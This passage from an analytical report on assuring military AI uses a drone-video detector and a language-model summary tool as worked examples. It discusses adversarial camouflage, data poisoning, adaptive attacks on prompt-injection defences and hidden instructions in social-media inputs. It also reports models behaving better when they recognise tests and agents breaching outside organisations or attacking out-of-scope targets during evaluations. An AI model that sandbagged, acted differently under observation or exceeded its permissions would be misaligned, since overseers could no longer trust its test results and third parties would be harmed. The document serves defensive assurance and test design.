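Each arrangement can miss a failure of the drone-video detector. Suppose the safety and security teams keep separate files, and radio trials show that the video is missing 0.5% of the time, at random. The safety team concludes that about one patrol in 200 will lack video when it reaches a wood, and accepts the risk. The security team accepts brief jamming because the link recovers within a minute and no secret leaks. Each conclusion is reasonable on its own, but an enemy who can see the patrol can jam the link every time it reaches a wood, and neither file covers jamming timed this way.

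Suppose a single safety argument covers everything, and a thief copies the network from the supplier's server. The theft does not look like a hazard, because the detector works as well as before and nobody is hurt. But the argument's limit of one in five on the miss rate under attack rests on the assumption that the enemy has no copy of the network. Safety staff who watch for accidents and near misses might not learn that this assumption had failed until roofs painted to fool the detector appeared. In a security file, the theft would count as a loss in itself.

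MOD keeps its existing security policy in force alongside JSP 936, but also requires teams to include AI-specific security risks in the security aspects of the wider safety case. Under the US manuals, the same evidence informs separate decisions. Testers report how attacks affect the mission, while security officials use the cyber results to decide on network access.

A combination seems better than either extreme, provided somebody maintains the connection. In *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (2019), Johnson and Kelly proposed one such combination, in which the two disciplines work separately but exchange information at agreed points. For the detector, the safety case would contain the claim about the miss rate, and the security file would hold the red team's evidence. A named person would have to reopen the safety case after a theft or a new form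 of jamming, a job that JSP 936 does not assign.

### Mappings between the frameworks

A clause-by-clause mapping would save allies a lot of work. Before British forces use AI from another country, the MOD requires the RAISO, through local delegates, to be satisfied that the AI meets UK policy. An American file on the detector might lack the ethical risk rating that JSP 936 requires, but contain poisoning tests that JSP 936 does not require. A mapping would show the British team which evidence it could reuse and what was still missing.

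The public directive describes its relationship to other frameworks only in general terms. MOD calls its principles "closely aligned with and complementary to" NATO's, without matching them one by one, and describes technical interoperability with partners as "a live discussion". It also requires teams to review the latest government and commercial standards, including optional ones. Each team therefore has to produce its own mapping, and two teams may reach different answers.

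Published mappings are more common among civil documents than military ones. NIST has issued crosswalks between its AI Risk Management Framework and other guidance, including ISO's guidance on AI risk management. The European Defence Agency's map covers mostly civil standards and does not compare what each one requires for defending against an attacker. A detailed mapping of how the military frameworks treat hostile action may have been published, but this is unconfirmed.

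### Disagreements that wording cannot settle

Even a complete mapping would leave four questions that depend on evidence from practice:

- **Adaptive opponents.** Manual 5000.99 gives cyber testers "freedom of exploration", which helps them find attacks that nobody listed. It is less clear what a failed search proves about the attacks they did not think of.
- **General-purpose models.** MOD includes large language models in JSP 936, while Manual 5000.101 excludes generative AI. The Department of Defense plans to cover the testing of generative AI in later editions of its February 2025 guidebook.
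- **Authority and speed.** JSP 936 sends riskier decisions to more senior people, while the fastest US buying routes avoid some later tests.
- **Compliance.** British teams can tailor requirements and the US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can approve exceptions. The effect depends on how often people use these powers, and for what.

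## Can tests support a claim against an opponent who adapts?

A clean test record can show that the drone-video detector rarely fails in conditions like those tested, but an opponent who adapts will look for other conditions. Testing the detector against attacks restores some confidence, but only for the attacks tried. Published experiments have produced conflicting results on how well such attacks work outside a laboratory.

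### What 1,000 clean trials show

Suppose the detector finds the vehicle in every one of *n* independent trials. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Testers can reject, with 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The highest failure rate they cannot reject is:

*p*<sub>max</sub> = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>

For 1,000 trials, that is about 0.30%. The 3/*n* rule that civil engineers use is an approximation of the same formula.

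Suppose the detector has only one weakness. It fails 80% of the time when a vehicle's roof has a certain arrangement of shapes, which appears by chance in 0.01% of natural scenes.

| | Natural scenes | An enemy who always displays the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| How often the pattern appears | 0.01% | 100% |
| Failures when it appears | 80% | 80% |
| Overall failure rate | 0.008% | 80% |

The testers' claim of "below 0.30%" is true for natural scenes by a wide margin. But 1,000 natural trials have only about an 8% chance of producing a failure, so the testers will probably never learn that the pattern exists. They would need about 37,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing one failure, and they might dismiss it as a fluke. An enemy who discovers the pattern can raise the failure rate 10,000-fold by painting it on every tank.

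Independent trials are also harder to collect than pictures, since a thousand pictures of the same lorry provide little evidence about other lorries. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, studied printed decals that hide vehicles from an overhead camera. Their main test set had 2,534 simulated views but only three vehicles, so they calculated the uncertainty by vehicle. This made the margins of error much wider than they would be for 2,534 independent trials.

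### What attack tests add

Suppose a red team tries 20 attacks on the detector, 200 times each, and none succeeds. For any single attack, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1.5%. A joint claim about all 20 has to allow for bad luck in any of them, so the testers divide their 5% allowance for error by 20:

1 − 0.0025<sup>1/200</sup> ≈ 3%

They can then say, with 95% confidence, that each of the 20 attacks succeeds less than about 3% of the time. This is much better evidence of how the system would perform against an enemy than the 1,000 natural trials. If the dangerous roof pattern had been among the 20, two tries would have had a 96% chance of exposing it.

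The 4,000 trials provide no evidence about a twenty-first attack. The formula works for repeated trials of one attack because those trials are similar. A new roof pattern may not resemble any of the first 20, and the enemy has a strong reason to choose one that doesn't.

Testers can partly solve this problem by sampling attackers instead of attacks. Suppose ten independent red teams each get a month to defeat the detector and all ten fail. If the enemy's specialists were like a team drawn at random from the same pool, the testers could be 95% confident that the specialists had less than a 26% chance of success. Unlike a result from a fixed list of attacks, this bound covers whatever such a team might invent. But 59 teams would have to fail to bring the bound below 5%, and the enemy may have better people or more time.

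An attack may also fail because the attacker is weak. When Shrestha and colleagues first attacked one image model, their decal worked on 0.5% of 1,879 simulated views, barely more than the 0.3% for a control decal, and the model looked almost immune. The large number of views made this estimate precise, but the attack being measured was poor. When the team corrected a fault in its search program, the rate rose to 5.9%.

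### Camouflage and printed patterns

Ordinary camouflage can seriously impair a detector even if the opponent knows nothing about its network. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 pictures of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle. They tested it on 303 real pictures of camouflaged ones, then added computer-generated camouflage to the training pictures and tested again. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends on both naming the vehicle correctly and placing the box around it accurately.

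| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncamouflaged only | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| With generated camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |

The extra training recovered almost half of the loss and did not worsen results on uncamouflaged vehicles. It did not help with multi-spectral covers, which change a vehicle's surface more than its outline and which the image generator drew badly. A version tuned on a few real examples did better on those covers but worse on camouflage overall. Training for the camouflage that developers expect may therefore not help with other kinds.

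These figures are not direct estimates of the drone-video detector's miss rates. Most of the pictures were close-ups from ground level, where the main difficulty was telling one type of vehicle from another. The crews had presumably also arranged their nets and branches to hide from people, so the results are weak evidence about camouflage that an enemy designs to fool a network.

Evidence on purpose-made patterns is more mixed. Shrestha and colleagues photographed two die-cast model vehicles with and without a decal, indoors and on a driveway. In the 21 pairs of photos taken at scaled heights that matched their simulation, the decal never hid the vehicle. The formula above puts the upper bound on its success rate at 13.3%. Their simulation had predicted 12.1%, and a decal with that success rate would still fail all 21 times about 7% of the time. The test therefore can't distinguish a useless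 decal from one that hides one vehicle in eight. They estimate that about 100 pairs would be enough to do so for this set-up, and they warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors.

The simulated results also show why an attack test needs a control. Against four detectors, the optimised decals succeeded between 2.9% and 6.8% of the time, compared with 1.1% to 4.9% for control decals of the same size. At least half of the apparent success came from having any object on the vehicle at all. Height had a larger effect. Against one model that labels every pixel, success fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. An army that tested the detector only from high altitude might miss a weakness that appears when the drone descends.

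A red team that relies on digital tests may also choose the wrong attack. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) compares digital tests with physical results that it credits to a 2022 study by Du and colleagues. In the digital tests, patterns on the ground around a car cut the detector's confidence that an object was there by 86%, while patterns on the roof cut it by 73%. In the physical results from a side street, the roof patterns were more effective, cutting confidence by 66% to 80%, compared with 25% to 57% for the ground patterns. A roof pattern moves with the car, while a small error in placing strips on the ground can spoil their effect.

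### Defences that looked strong until the attacker adapted

The clearest evidence about adaptation comes from language models, because an attacker can revise text far more easily than a painted roof. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) examined 12 published defences, some meant to stop users from talking a model into breaking its rules and others to stop prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

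For two of the defences, a standard set of fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants. In one comparison, the fixed attacks failed in every scenario, so a tester who used only those attacks would have reported a perfect score. People found successful attacks in all of the same scenarios.

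These results are strong evidence against trusting a fixed list of attacks. They are weaker evidence about how often real attackers would succeed, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately assumed ample computing power and did not study how much effort an enemy would need to break each defence. They do report a similar history for image classifiers, where variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke defences published at leading conferences.

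*Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) also reports that two adaptive attacks defeated fixed defences, and attributes this to the attacker's ability to learn from each failed attempt, which the defences lacked. According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), adaptive testing of defences for AI agents that browse the web is still limited in scope. In that benchmark, the attacker knows how the defence works and gets up to ten rounds of queries, but has no copy of the model. A defence that survives ten rounds might not survive a hundred, so even an adaptive test needs a stated limit on the attacker's queries.

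### Poisoned training data

A backdoor is the extreme case of the rare roof pattern. Natural scenes may never contain its trigger.

A very large training set may not protect a model from poisoned data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports experiments on language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In these experiments, 250 poisoned documents compromised all the models to a similar degree, although the largest models learned from more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

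If image detectors behave the same way, which these experiments did not test, larger data sets would favour the attacker. If an inspector checks 200 training pictures at random and can recognise a poisoned one, the chance of finding at least one of 250 poisoned pictures is 99% in a set of 10,000 but only 5% in a set of a million. An army would then get more protection from controlling where its pictures come from than from sampling them afterwards.

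### What certified robustness proves

Certified robustness can cover attacks that nobody has tried, if they stay within a set limit. In one approach, a program cuts the picture into 100 vertical strips and a network classifies each strip without seeing the others. The program then uses the most common answer as the classification for the whole picture.

Suppose 70 strips vote "tank", 30 vote "no tank", and a printed patch can touch at most 12 strips. Even if the patch changes all 12 votes, "tank" still wins by 58 to 42, whatever pattern is on the patch. If the vote had been 60 to 40, the patch could have turned it into 48 to 52, and there would be no guarantee. A patch cannot change the result if the winner's lead is more than twice the number of strips the patch can touch.

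The proof shows that the answer will not change, but not that it is correct. If the strips vote "no tank" over a well-hidden tank, the guarantee applies to that wrong answer too. The guarantee also limits the patch's size in pixels, while a pattern painted by an enemy has a fixed size in metres. If each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, a two-metre pattern is 40 pixels wide. When the drone flies at half the height with the same camera, the pattern is 80 pixels wide and may exceed the limit. The guarantee would therefore need a minimum flying height.

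Certification results on test pictures also may not hold for pictures an enemy chooses, because each proof covers only one picture. Testers might report that 60% of their test pictures have a large enough lead in the vote for a proof, but an enemy can choose backgrounds that leave the vote close. Shrestha and colleagues mention certified defences as possible protection against their decals but did not test any.

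*Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) describes a defence for a language model that includes a proof that an attacker cannot authorise an action. In tests, all 12 attempts to do so failed. Those failures alone would only show that such attacks succeed less than about 22% of the time, so nearly all the confidence comes from the proof. The proof does not cover the rest of the model's behaviour, for which there are only measurements. The defence held in 94% of cases against a fixed set of attacks and in 87% against attackers who adapted.

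A similar division could work for the detector. Engineers could try to prove simple properties of the conventional code around the network, such as that an empty picture never produces a "road clear" message, and leave red teams to test the network's miss rate.

### Why many laboratory attacks fail outdoors

Sceptics reply that designed patterns are less of a threat than laboratory results suggest. The best evidence for this view is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), which recreated three published attacks that hide road signs and tried them on four commercial cars. The study tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack three times each, and in 28 of them the attack never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers when attacks designed on one research model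 were tried on another.

Memory appears to be part of the reason. Three of the four cars remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even after the researchers hid it for a minute, so an attacker had to fool the camera whenever it might detect the sign. If a roof pattern hides a tank in 90% of views, and the drone gets ten independent views and remembers every tank it detects, the tank escapes detection only 35% of the time. But memory helps an enemy who uses decoys. A decoy that fools the detector in 10% of views would leave a false detection in memory 65% of the time after ten views. Wang and colleagues also concluded that memory makes it harder to hide a sign than to make the car detect a false one.

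Other work suggests that the evidence for designed patterns is weaker than it appears. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) used 1:24 scale model cars for its "real-world" tests. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) points out that many methods produce conspicuous patterns or need colours that are hard to achieve with real pigments and fabrics. A conspicuous pattern on a roof might fool the network but still attract the analyst's attention.

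But the two remaining combinations in the car tests each worked in all three runs, both on stop signs and against the same car. One of the attacks used had succeeded less than 20% of the time in its original paper, so a product can be more vulnerable than a research model. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) had already reported consistent success against a commercial car in real driving. The failures are also weaker evidence than they seem, because three failed runs rule out only success rates above 63%.

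Wang and colleagues tested fixed attacks, using patterns they designed on substitute models and did not revise for each car. Their results are good evidence that an enemy cannot rely on a pattern copied from a research paper, but weak evidence about a laboratory that has captured a command-post computer and can spend months refining its own patterns. Physical attackers adapt more slowly than the attackers in the language-model experiments, because each new attempt needs paint, a vehicle and a flight. An army therefore has more time to respond, but it still doesn't know how many attempts the enemy will need.

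### What ranges and simulators cannot reproduce

MOD's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)*, a reform paper updated on 30 January 2026, describes serious obstacles to answering that question through an army's own trials. The paper sets out the Future Advantage Through Evaluation programme and covers all kinds of military equipment. MOD warns that advanced adversary systems "cannot be usefully represented in live or isolated virtual testing". It also considers realistic testing of highly integrated, adaptive systems within the UK neither practical nor affordable.

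Some threats to the detector are harder to reproduce in tests than others. Testers can easily copy decoys and painted roofs once they know what to paint, but MOD expects hostile radio conditions, including jamming, to be complex and difficult to reproduce on UK ranges. Satellites now watch outdoor trials persistently, so an enemy might photograph the roof patterns that defeat the detector. Testing in a simulator keeps the patterns out of sight, but the simulator can represent only what its designers know.

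MOD proposes combining simulation, range trials and data from exercises and operations. The word "isolated" in its warning is important because the ministry wants to connect its simulators to one another and to live trials. Its ranges often lack the equipment to record and share the data needed to check a simulator's accuracy. MOD also considers field testing underused and plans mobile facilities for it. Its principles for test services include using threats based on intelligence, but the paper doesn't call for independent attackers or for publishing failure rates.

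QinetiQ, which runs several UK ranges, made a similar case in 2019. In *The Test and Evaluation of Intelligent Autonomous Systems (IAS)*, Figueiredo, Cook and Biggs wrote that testing alone was unlikely to give satisfactory assurance for such systems. They proposed starting in simulation, feeding in live data, and then flying the real system while the other aircraft remained simulated. Later trials would bring real aircraft gradually closer together. QinetiQ sells testing services, but the sequence makes sense for managing accident risk, because each step limits the damage if something goes wrong. To test the system against an opponent, every step also needs people who are trying to make it fail.

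### Trials that would settle the matter

Field trials with independent attackers and published failure rates would resolve much of this dispute. They would need full-size vehicles, a real drone and working analysts. Before the trials, the army would state the claim being tested, such as the safety case's claim that the miss rate under attack is at most one in five, and fix each team's time, money and access. Several teams would then work separately, some with a copy of the network and others without one.

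Each team would first search for its best attack, then measure it in fresh trials. Reporting results from the search itself would exaggerate the attack's success, because the pattern that did best was probably also lucky. If the detector then missed 12 of 100 tanks carrying the final pattern, testers could say with 95% confidence that its miss rate against that pattern was no higher than about 19%. Testing another 100 tanks with plain panels of the same size would show how much of the effect came from the pattern.

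The army could keep the patterns secret and still publish the number of attempts, the access each team had, and the failures of both the attacks and the detector. It should report results for each type of vehicle, because an average across all targets could conceal a failure to detect one type. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (2025), which covers systems that recognise drones by their radio signals, counts an attack as successful if it hides the target drone and leaves other signals detectable.

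DARPA's SABER exercises might supply some of this evidence if the agency publishes the results. If teams without access to the network kept failing against full-size vehicles while teams with a copy succeeded, armies could reasonably put more effort into protecting the network and less into testing against copied patterns. If teams without access also succeeded within weeks, a clean record against known attacks would be a poor reason to let patrols depend on the detector.

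## Can general-purpose models be assured under these frameworks?

The drone-video detector has one job, so testers can design trials for it and a red team knows what counts as a failure. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and its supplier often tells customers little about the training data. An army can still build a narrow application around the model and collect evidence about that application, but researchers disagree about whether such evidence is good enough when an opponent is trying to exploit the underlying model.

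Suppose the command post adds a commercial large language model to draft an evening summary for the brigade commander from the detector's log, patrol reports and local social media posts.

### What the frameworks ask for

| Usual requirement | The detector | The language model |
|---|---|---|
| A stated use | Box military vehicles | The supplier states many; the army has to choose one |
| A bounded ODD | Daylight, open farmland | Almost any text, including text that an enemy wrote |
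| Records of training data | The developers hold every picture | The supplier may not disclose them |
| A known version | The army decides when to retrain | The supplier may replace the model |
| A right answer for each test | A labelled vehicle | Many acceptable summaries, which people have to judge |

Secret training data also undermines the tests. Manual 5000.101 requires that independent test data share no examples with the training data. The manual excludes generative AI, but this rule makes sense for any model. An army cannot check for overlap if a model was trained on an undisclosed collection of web pages. It would have to write new patrol reports for its tests and keep them from the supplier.

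MOD expects the same confidence in a supplier's AI as in its own, but may lack the information to reach it. For *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security*, Powell and Oswald (2024) interviewed 28 people from government, industry and academia. One called the origin of data the "biggest issue" with bought-in AI, because of the risk of poisoning and bias. Copyright concerns discourage suppliers from being open about where their data comes from. Powell and Oswald recommend that supplier and customer write the assurance case together, with contract terms that oblige the supplier to share information. A customer who has no relationship with the supplier must gather all the evidence alone.

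In 2024 guidance, the US Army also told developers of generative AI applications to document training data sources, Executive Gov reported. The developers of the summary tool could list every patrol report they used to adapt the model, but not the data the supplier used to train it.

### The case against commercial models

*Mind the Gap*, by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the messaging service Signal, cites this gap as a reason to keep commercial models out of military systems. Military and safety-critical engineering depends on traceability, a record of everything that went into a system, which engineers use to show that nobody tampered with it. Commercial models lack that record for their data and for the many people who help train them. Someone paid to rate a model's answers could deliberately give bad ones high ratings, and an outsider could plant poisoned pages on websites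 the supplier is likely to copy.

The three researchers also argue that protections added later cannot repair the model. Attackers can write inputs that bypass its safety rules, and can extract training data or copy its behaviour only by querying it. If an army adapts a public model for military work, its enemies can practise attacks on the closely related public version. The researchers conclude that commercial models may be impossible to secure to the level that military use requires. Building a separate military model would improve traceability, but that model would still make mistakes and could still leak its training data.

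The evidence that attacks exist is strong, and adaptive attackers have since beaten most of the published defences they tried. But *Mind the Gap* claims that attackers can always construct attacks that transfer across all existing models, which no finite set of experiments could establish. Making a model produce forbidden text also does no military harm unless a person or another machine acts on that text.

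The objection is strongest for intelligence and targeting, the uses that most concern the three researchers. They describe a contractor's product that writes targeting reports from public sources. An enemy can plant false information in those sources without breaking into any system. The evening summary has the same weakness because it draws on social media.

### Assuring the application

Supporters of application-level assurance accept that the model may misbehave and try to limit the consequences by narrowing its task, restricting its permissions, testing the whole system and monitoring it in use. Answering questions about the MOD's policies and regulations might be one such narrow task. Stotles' *DAIC LLM Next Phase*, a record of a £200,000 contract, describes an experimental MOD tool for this purpose. The tool uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program finds relevant passages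 and the model answers from them, so a reader who doubts an answer can check the passage.

The team responsible for the summary could define an operational design domain (ODD) of English patrol reports in a standard format, with at most 50 a day. It could also prevent the model from sending messages, running code or reaching the internet. Conventional software would enforce those limits, so engineers could verify them with ordinary methods. If an enemy hid an instruction in a social media post, the model might follow it but would have no way to order a strike.

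Permissions cannot stop the model from leaving out a warning, because its task requires choosing what to include. That calls for a control outside the model, such as an ordinary program that could check that every patrol report's number appears in the summary and print any missing report in full. The program would catch an omitted report but not a misleading sentence about one, so an analyst would still need to compare the important entries with the originals. Removing social media from the inputs would close one route of attack but would also remove some information.

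The application may not stay narrow. The law firm Hogan Lovells gives the fictional example of a tool that a defence organisation buys to sort sensor data. A contractor later connects it to another system, and its output helps someone decide where to send a drone. The original tests could all have been sound without covering that use. The firm recommends permissions, hard technical limits, audit logs and agreed processes for approving changes. For the summary, the approval should list every system that may receive it, and software should prevent it from reaching any others.

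Frequent updates make assurance harder still. In its January AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its digital office, CDAO, to arrange for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. If a person needs ten minutes to check each summary, 1,000 trials take about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. One checker would spend almost the whole 30 days supporting a claim that the new model omits a warning in fewer than 0.3% of cases, before any red-teaming began. More checkers and some automated tests would help, but the work would have to be repeated for every new model.

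### The UK's AI Model Arena

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) can compare suppliers' models on defence tasks using the AI Model Arena, which went live in March 2026. The MOD's November 2025 announcement, *Launching the AI Model Arena*, lists performance, reliability, robustness and security as the four categories of assessment. The platform can assess up to 100 models at once, using requirements drawn from sources such as JSP 936.

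Fawcett (2025) explains three of the categories in *The AI Model Arena*, an article published by Advai, which built the platform. Reliability means consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness in edge conditions, and security in adversarial conditions. By this account, the Arena does test hostile action, including attempts to deceive or disrupt a model. Neither the ministry nor Advai says how much time, money or access the attacker has.

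The Arena runs identical tests on every model submitted for a given use. This makes ordinary performance easy to compare, but it is less useful for comparing resistance to attack, because a roof pattern designed to fool one detector may barely affect another. It would be fairer to give a red team ten days and the same access for each model, and let it choose different attacks. The Arena also gives suppliers feedback and shows live rankings, so suppliers may tune their models to the tests unless the testers keep some cases hidden. EASA warns of the same problem with reused test data.

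MOD presents the Arena as an early filter, with fuller testing before deployment for the models it selects, so a good score should not count as approval. Advai claims that the platform evaluates up to 20 times as many models as a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money, but gives no figures on how many dangerous weaknesses the faster process misses.

It is unconfirmed whether the Arena has assessed a general-purpose model. Advai lists information retrieval as a possible use case, which would suit a language model. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, a competition notice from September 2026, calls for object detection for a swarm of autonomous drones, a task much closer to that of the drone-video detector. Suppliers would first compete on a common dataset, then work with military users in October on increasingly representative data, with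 a further stage in early 2027. The notice does not mention attack tests.

### US guidance on generative AI

The Pentagon already uses general-purpose models on a large scale. Its GenAI.mil portal added ChatGPT and Grok to Google's Gemini on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that more than 1.7 million people had used the portal by then. Both new tools are accredited to handle controlled unclassified information, but that accreditation concerns data protection and is not evidence that their answers are correct.

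Official advice has favoured judging each use separately. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), the result of a 16-month review, listed security vulnerabilities and limited test techniques among generative AI's problems. It urged leaders to deploy the technology only where it is well suited and to include test teams in pilot projects. CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024) announced a self-assessment for project teams, with a guide for deciding whether they need generative AI.

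CDAO has also paid for tests. DefenseScoop (2024) reported a one-year contract with Scale AI for a test framework, and DefenseScoop (2025) described a pilot in which outsiders probed chatbots for use in military medicine. Congress then required a common assessment framework by June 2027, in a law reproduced in AGORA, a public database of AI policy (*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533*, 2025).

| Tool | What it measures or checks | Hostile action |
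|---|---|---|
| Scale AI's framework | Performance on military support tasks, such as organising findings from after-action reports | Not mentioned in the published description |
| Medical chatbot pilot | Flaws that participants could provoke, including bias | Uses adversarial methods, but an enemy may have different aims |
| GenAI Toolkit | Whether a team has considered the risks at each stage of a project | Probably asks about attacks, as the older toolkit it builds on does; runs no tests itself |
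| Section 1533 framework | Performance, documentation, ethics, security and test procedures | Requires security standards but does not explicitly require attack tests |

Section 1533 supports the application-level view, because it requires the depth of assessment to reflect the risk of the final use. The department must assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but a system counts as major only if at least 500 people use it each year. GenAI.mil easily passes that threshold, but the evening summary might not, even though a warning missing from it could send a patrol into an ambush.

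Section 1532 of the same law generally bars the department from using AI from DeepSeek and from companies in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban removes some possible sources of tampering but provides no evidence about the training data of the models still allowed.

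It is unclear how much of the 2024 guidance still applies. In its January strategy, the Department of War lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove and orders CDAO to align existing AI guidance with that strategy. CDAO reportedly became the Super Intelligence Office in November (Soldier Systems, *Department of War Redesignates CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026).

### Models that recognise tests and agents that leave them

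Application tests assume that a model will behave in service as it did in testing. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model recognised many test scenarios as tests and then generally behaved unusually well. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) found that models were less likely to act covertly when they reasoned that they were being evaluated.

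Suppose a model recognises 80% of test cases as tests and never fails on those, but fails on 5% of the rest. Testers will measure a failure rate of 1%, but the rate in service will be 5% if nothing there resembles a test. Testers can reduce this error by replaying real patrol reports, hiding test cases in ordinary work and reporting results separately for cases in which the model mentioned a test. Because a model might recognise a test without mentioning it, they also need to compare test results with checks on its work in service.

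Several incidents in the summer of 2026 involved agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision:

- OpenAI's technical report in August found that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cyber evaluation in July.
- METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, investigated and concluded that the agents' main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them.
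- Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in a full simulation, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards off attacked targets outside its assigned scope in 29.2% of runs.

These were tests of cyber skills, so they are weak evidence about a model that only writes summaries and has no tools. They matter more for an agent that can run code or send orders. The Anthropic case also shows that limits on an agent's access can fail because of a simple configuration mistake. Testers should therefore check those limits before the test begins, run the agent on machines with no connection to outside networks, and keep the scoring system where the agent cannot reach it. They should count any action outside the agent's permissions as a failure, even if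 the agent completes the task.

### How to check whether application controls are enough

An army could test its controls by running the same attacks with each control on and off. A red team with a stated budget might plant instructions in 100 batches of reports, with one warning in each batch. Suppose the summary omits the warning in 12 batches when the numbering check is off, and the commander receives all 100 warnings when it is on. Testers could then say with 95% confidence that those attacks suppress a warning less than about 3% of the time when the check is on. They would also know that the check, rather than the model, provided the protection.

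They should then repeat the trial with other suppliers' models and after each update. If the results stay within the agreed limit, the army has good reason to rely on its controls without seeing the training data. But if each new model fails in ways the controls miss, evidence from one version will be a poor guide to the next.

Records of performance in service also matter, because a red team may not anticipate what an enemy will do. Analysts could compare a random sample of summaries with the original reports, and units could report failures to a shared database. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next US defence bill includes an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme, though it does not appear to have become law.

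If 50 applications use the same model, one hidden weakness could affect all of them on the same day, even though 50 officials approved them separately. No single application team can see this risk. Whenever a red team finds an attack that works on one application, it should try the same attack on the others. If the same planted text defeats many of them, the officials will have underestimated the risk by assessing each application separately, and the army will need evidence about the model itself, much of which only the supplier can provide.

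## Who should authorise use, and how fast?

One senior official could judge all 50 applications of a shared model together, but would take longer than 50 separate officials and know less about each unit's mission. The choice of official affects both how long troops wait for a useful system and how many bad systems reach them.

### Who is in a position to decide

In the UK, the official or body accountable for the risk makes the decision, and more senior people decide on riskier projects. For the drone-video detector, the official can compare the ambushes a missed tank might cause with those patrols already suffer without the detector. But the same official often wants the project to succeed and may have promised a delivery date.

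An independent tester has no such stake. The US Director of Operational Test and Evaluation reports on major weapons to the defense secretary and Congress, but does not decide whether to field them. This limit is sensible because a tester can measure how many hidden tanks the detector misses, but has no special authority to say how many ambushes are acceptable. Testers with a veto would also be blamed more for a bad system than for a late one, so they might ask for more trials than the army needs.

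A senior panel can weigh consequences that a project office might overlook, such as the reaction of allies. Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon policy official, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that senior reviewers made the final decision on autonomous weapons, while a working group assembled the information they needed. Such a panel relies on the evidence in a file, so its decision can't be more reliable than the tests that produced that evidence.

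Commanders in the field have up-to-date knowledge of the enemy, and Project Agincourt, a Pentagon effort to adopt autonomous systems faster, would give them more freedom to choose their own systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October 2026 letter from the project's leaders, who promise that systems "will not be declared ready on paper" and that exercises, competitions and combat will determine which ones spread. But one commander sees very few cases. After 20 missions without a failure, a commander can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 14%. If 100 units each had the same record and pooled their results, the limit would fall to 0.15%, provided the enemy had not adapted. Combat evidence also arrives after troops have begun to depend on the system.

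In one possible division of the work, testers would state what the evidence supports, the risk owner would decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and commanders could narrow the approved use but not widen it. US policy on autonomous weapons already includes part of this arrangement by requiring commanders to use the weapons in ways consistent with their testing and approval.

### Which weapons need senior review under Directive 3000.09

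The Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Such a weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second.

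The table applies the rules to some invented systems.

| System | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The drone-video detector | No | The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapons. |
| An armed drone that attacks only the vehicles an analyst selects | No | It is "semi-autonomous". |
| A gun that shoots down drones attacking a base while an operator supervises | No | It defends people locally against equipment, in an attack that leaves little time. |
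| A similar gun that protects an uncrewed ship | No | A separate exemption covers the defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. |
| A jammer that disables drones by itself | No | It uses no lethal or physical force, and its target is equipment. |
| An armed drone that searches for tanks and attacks them by itself | Yes | No exemption applies. |

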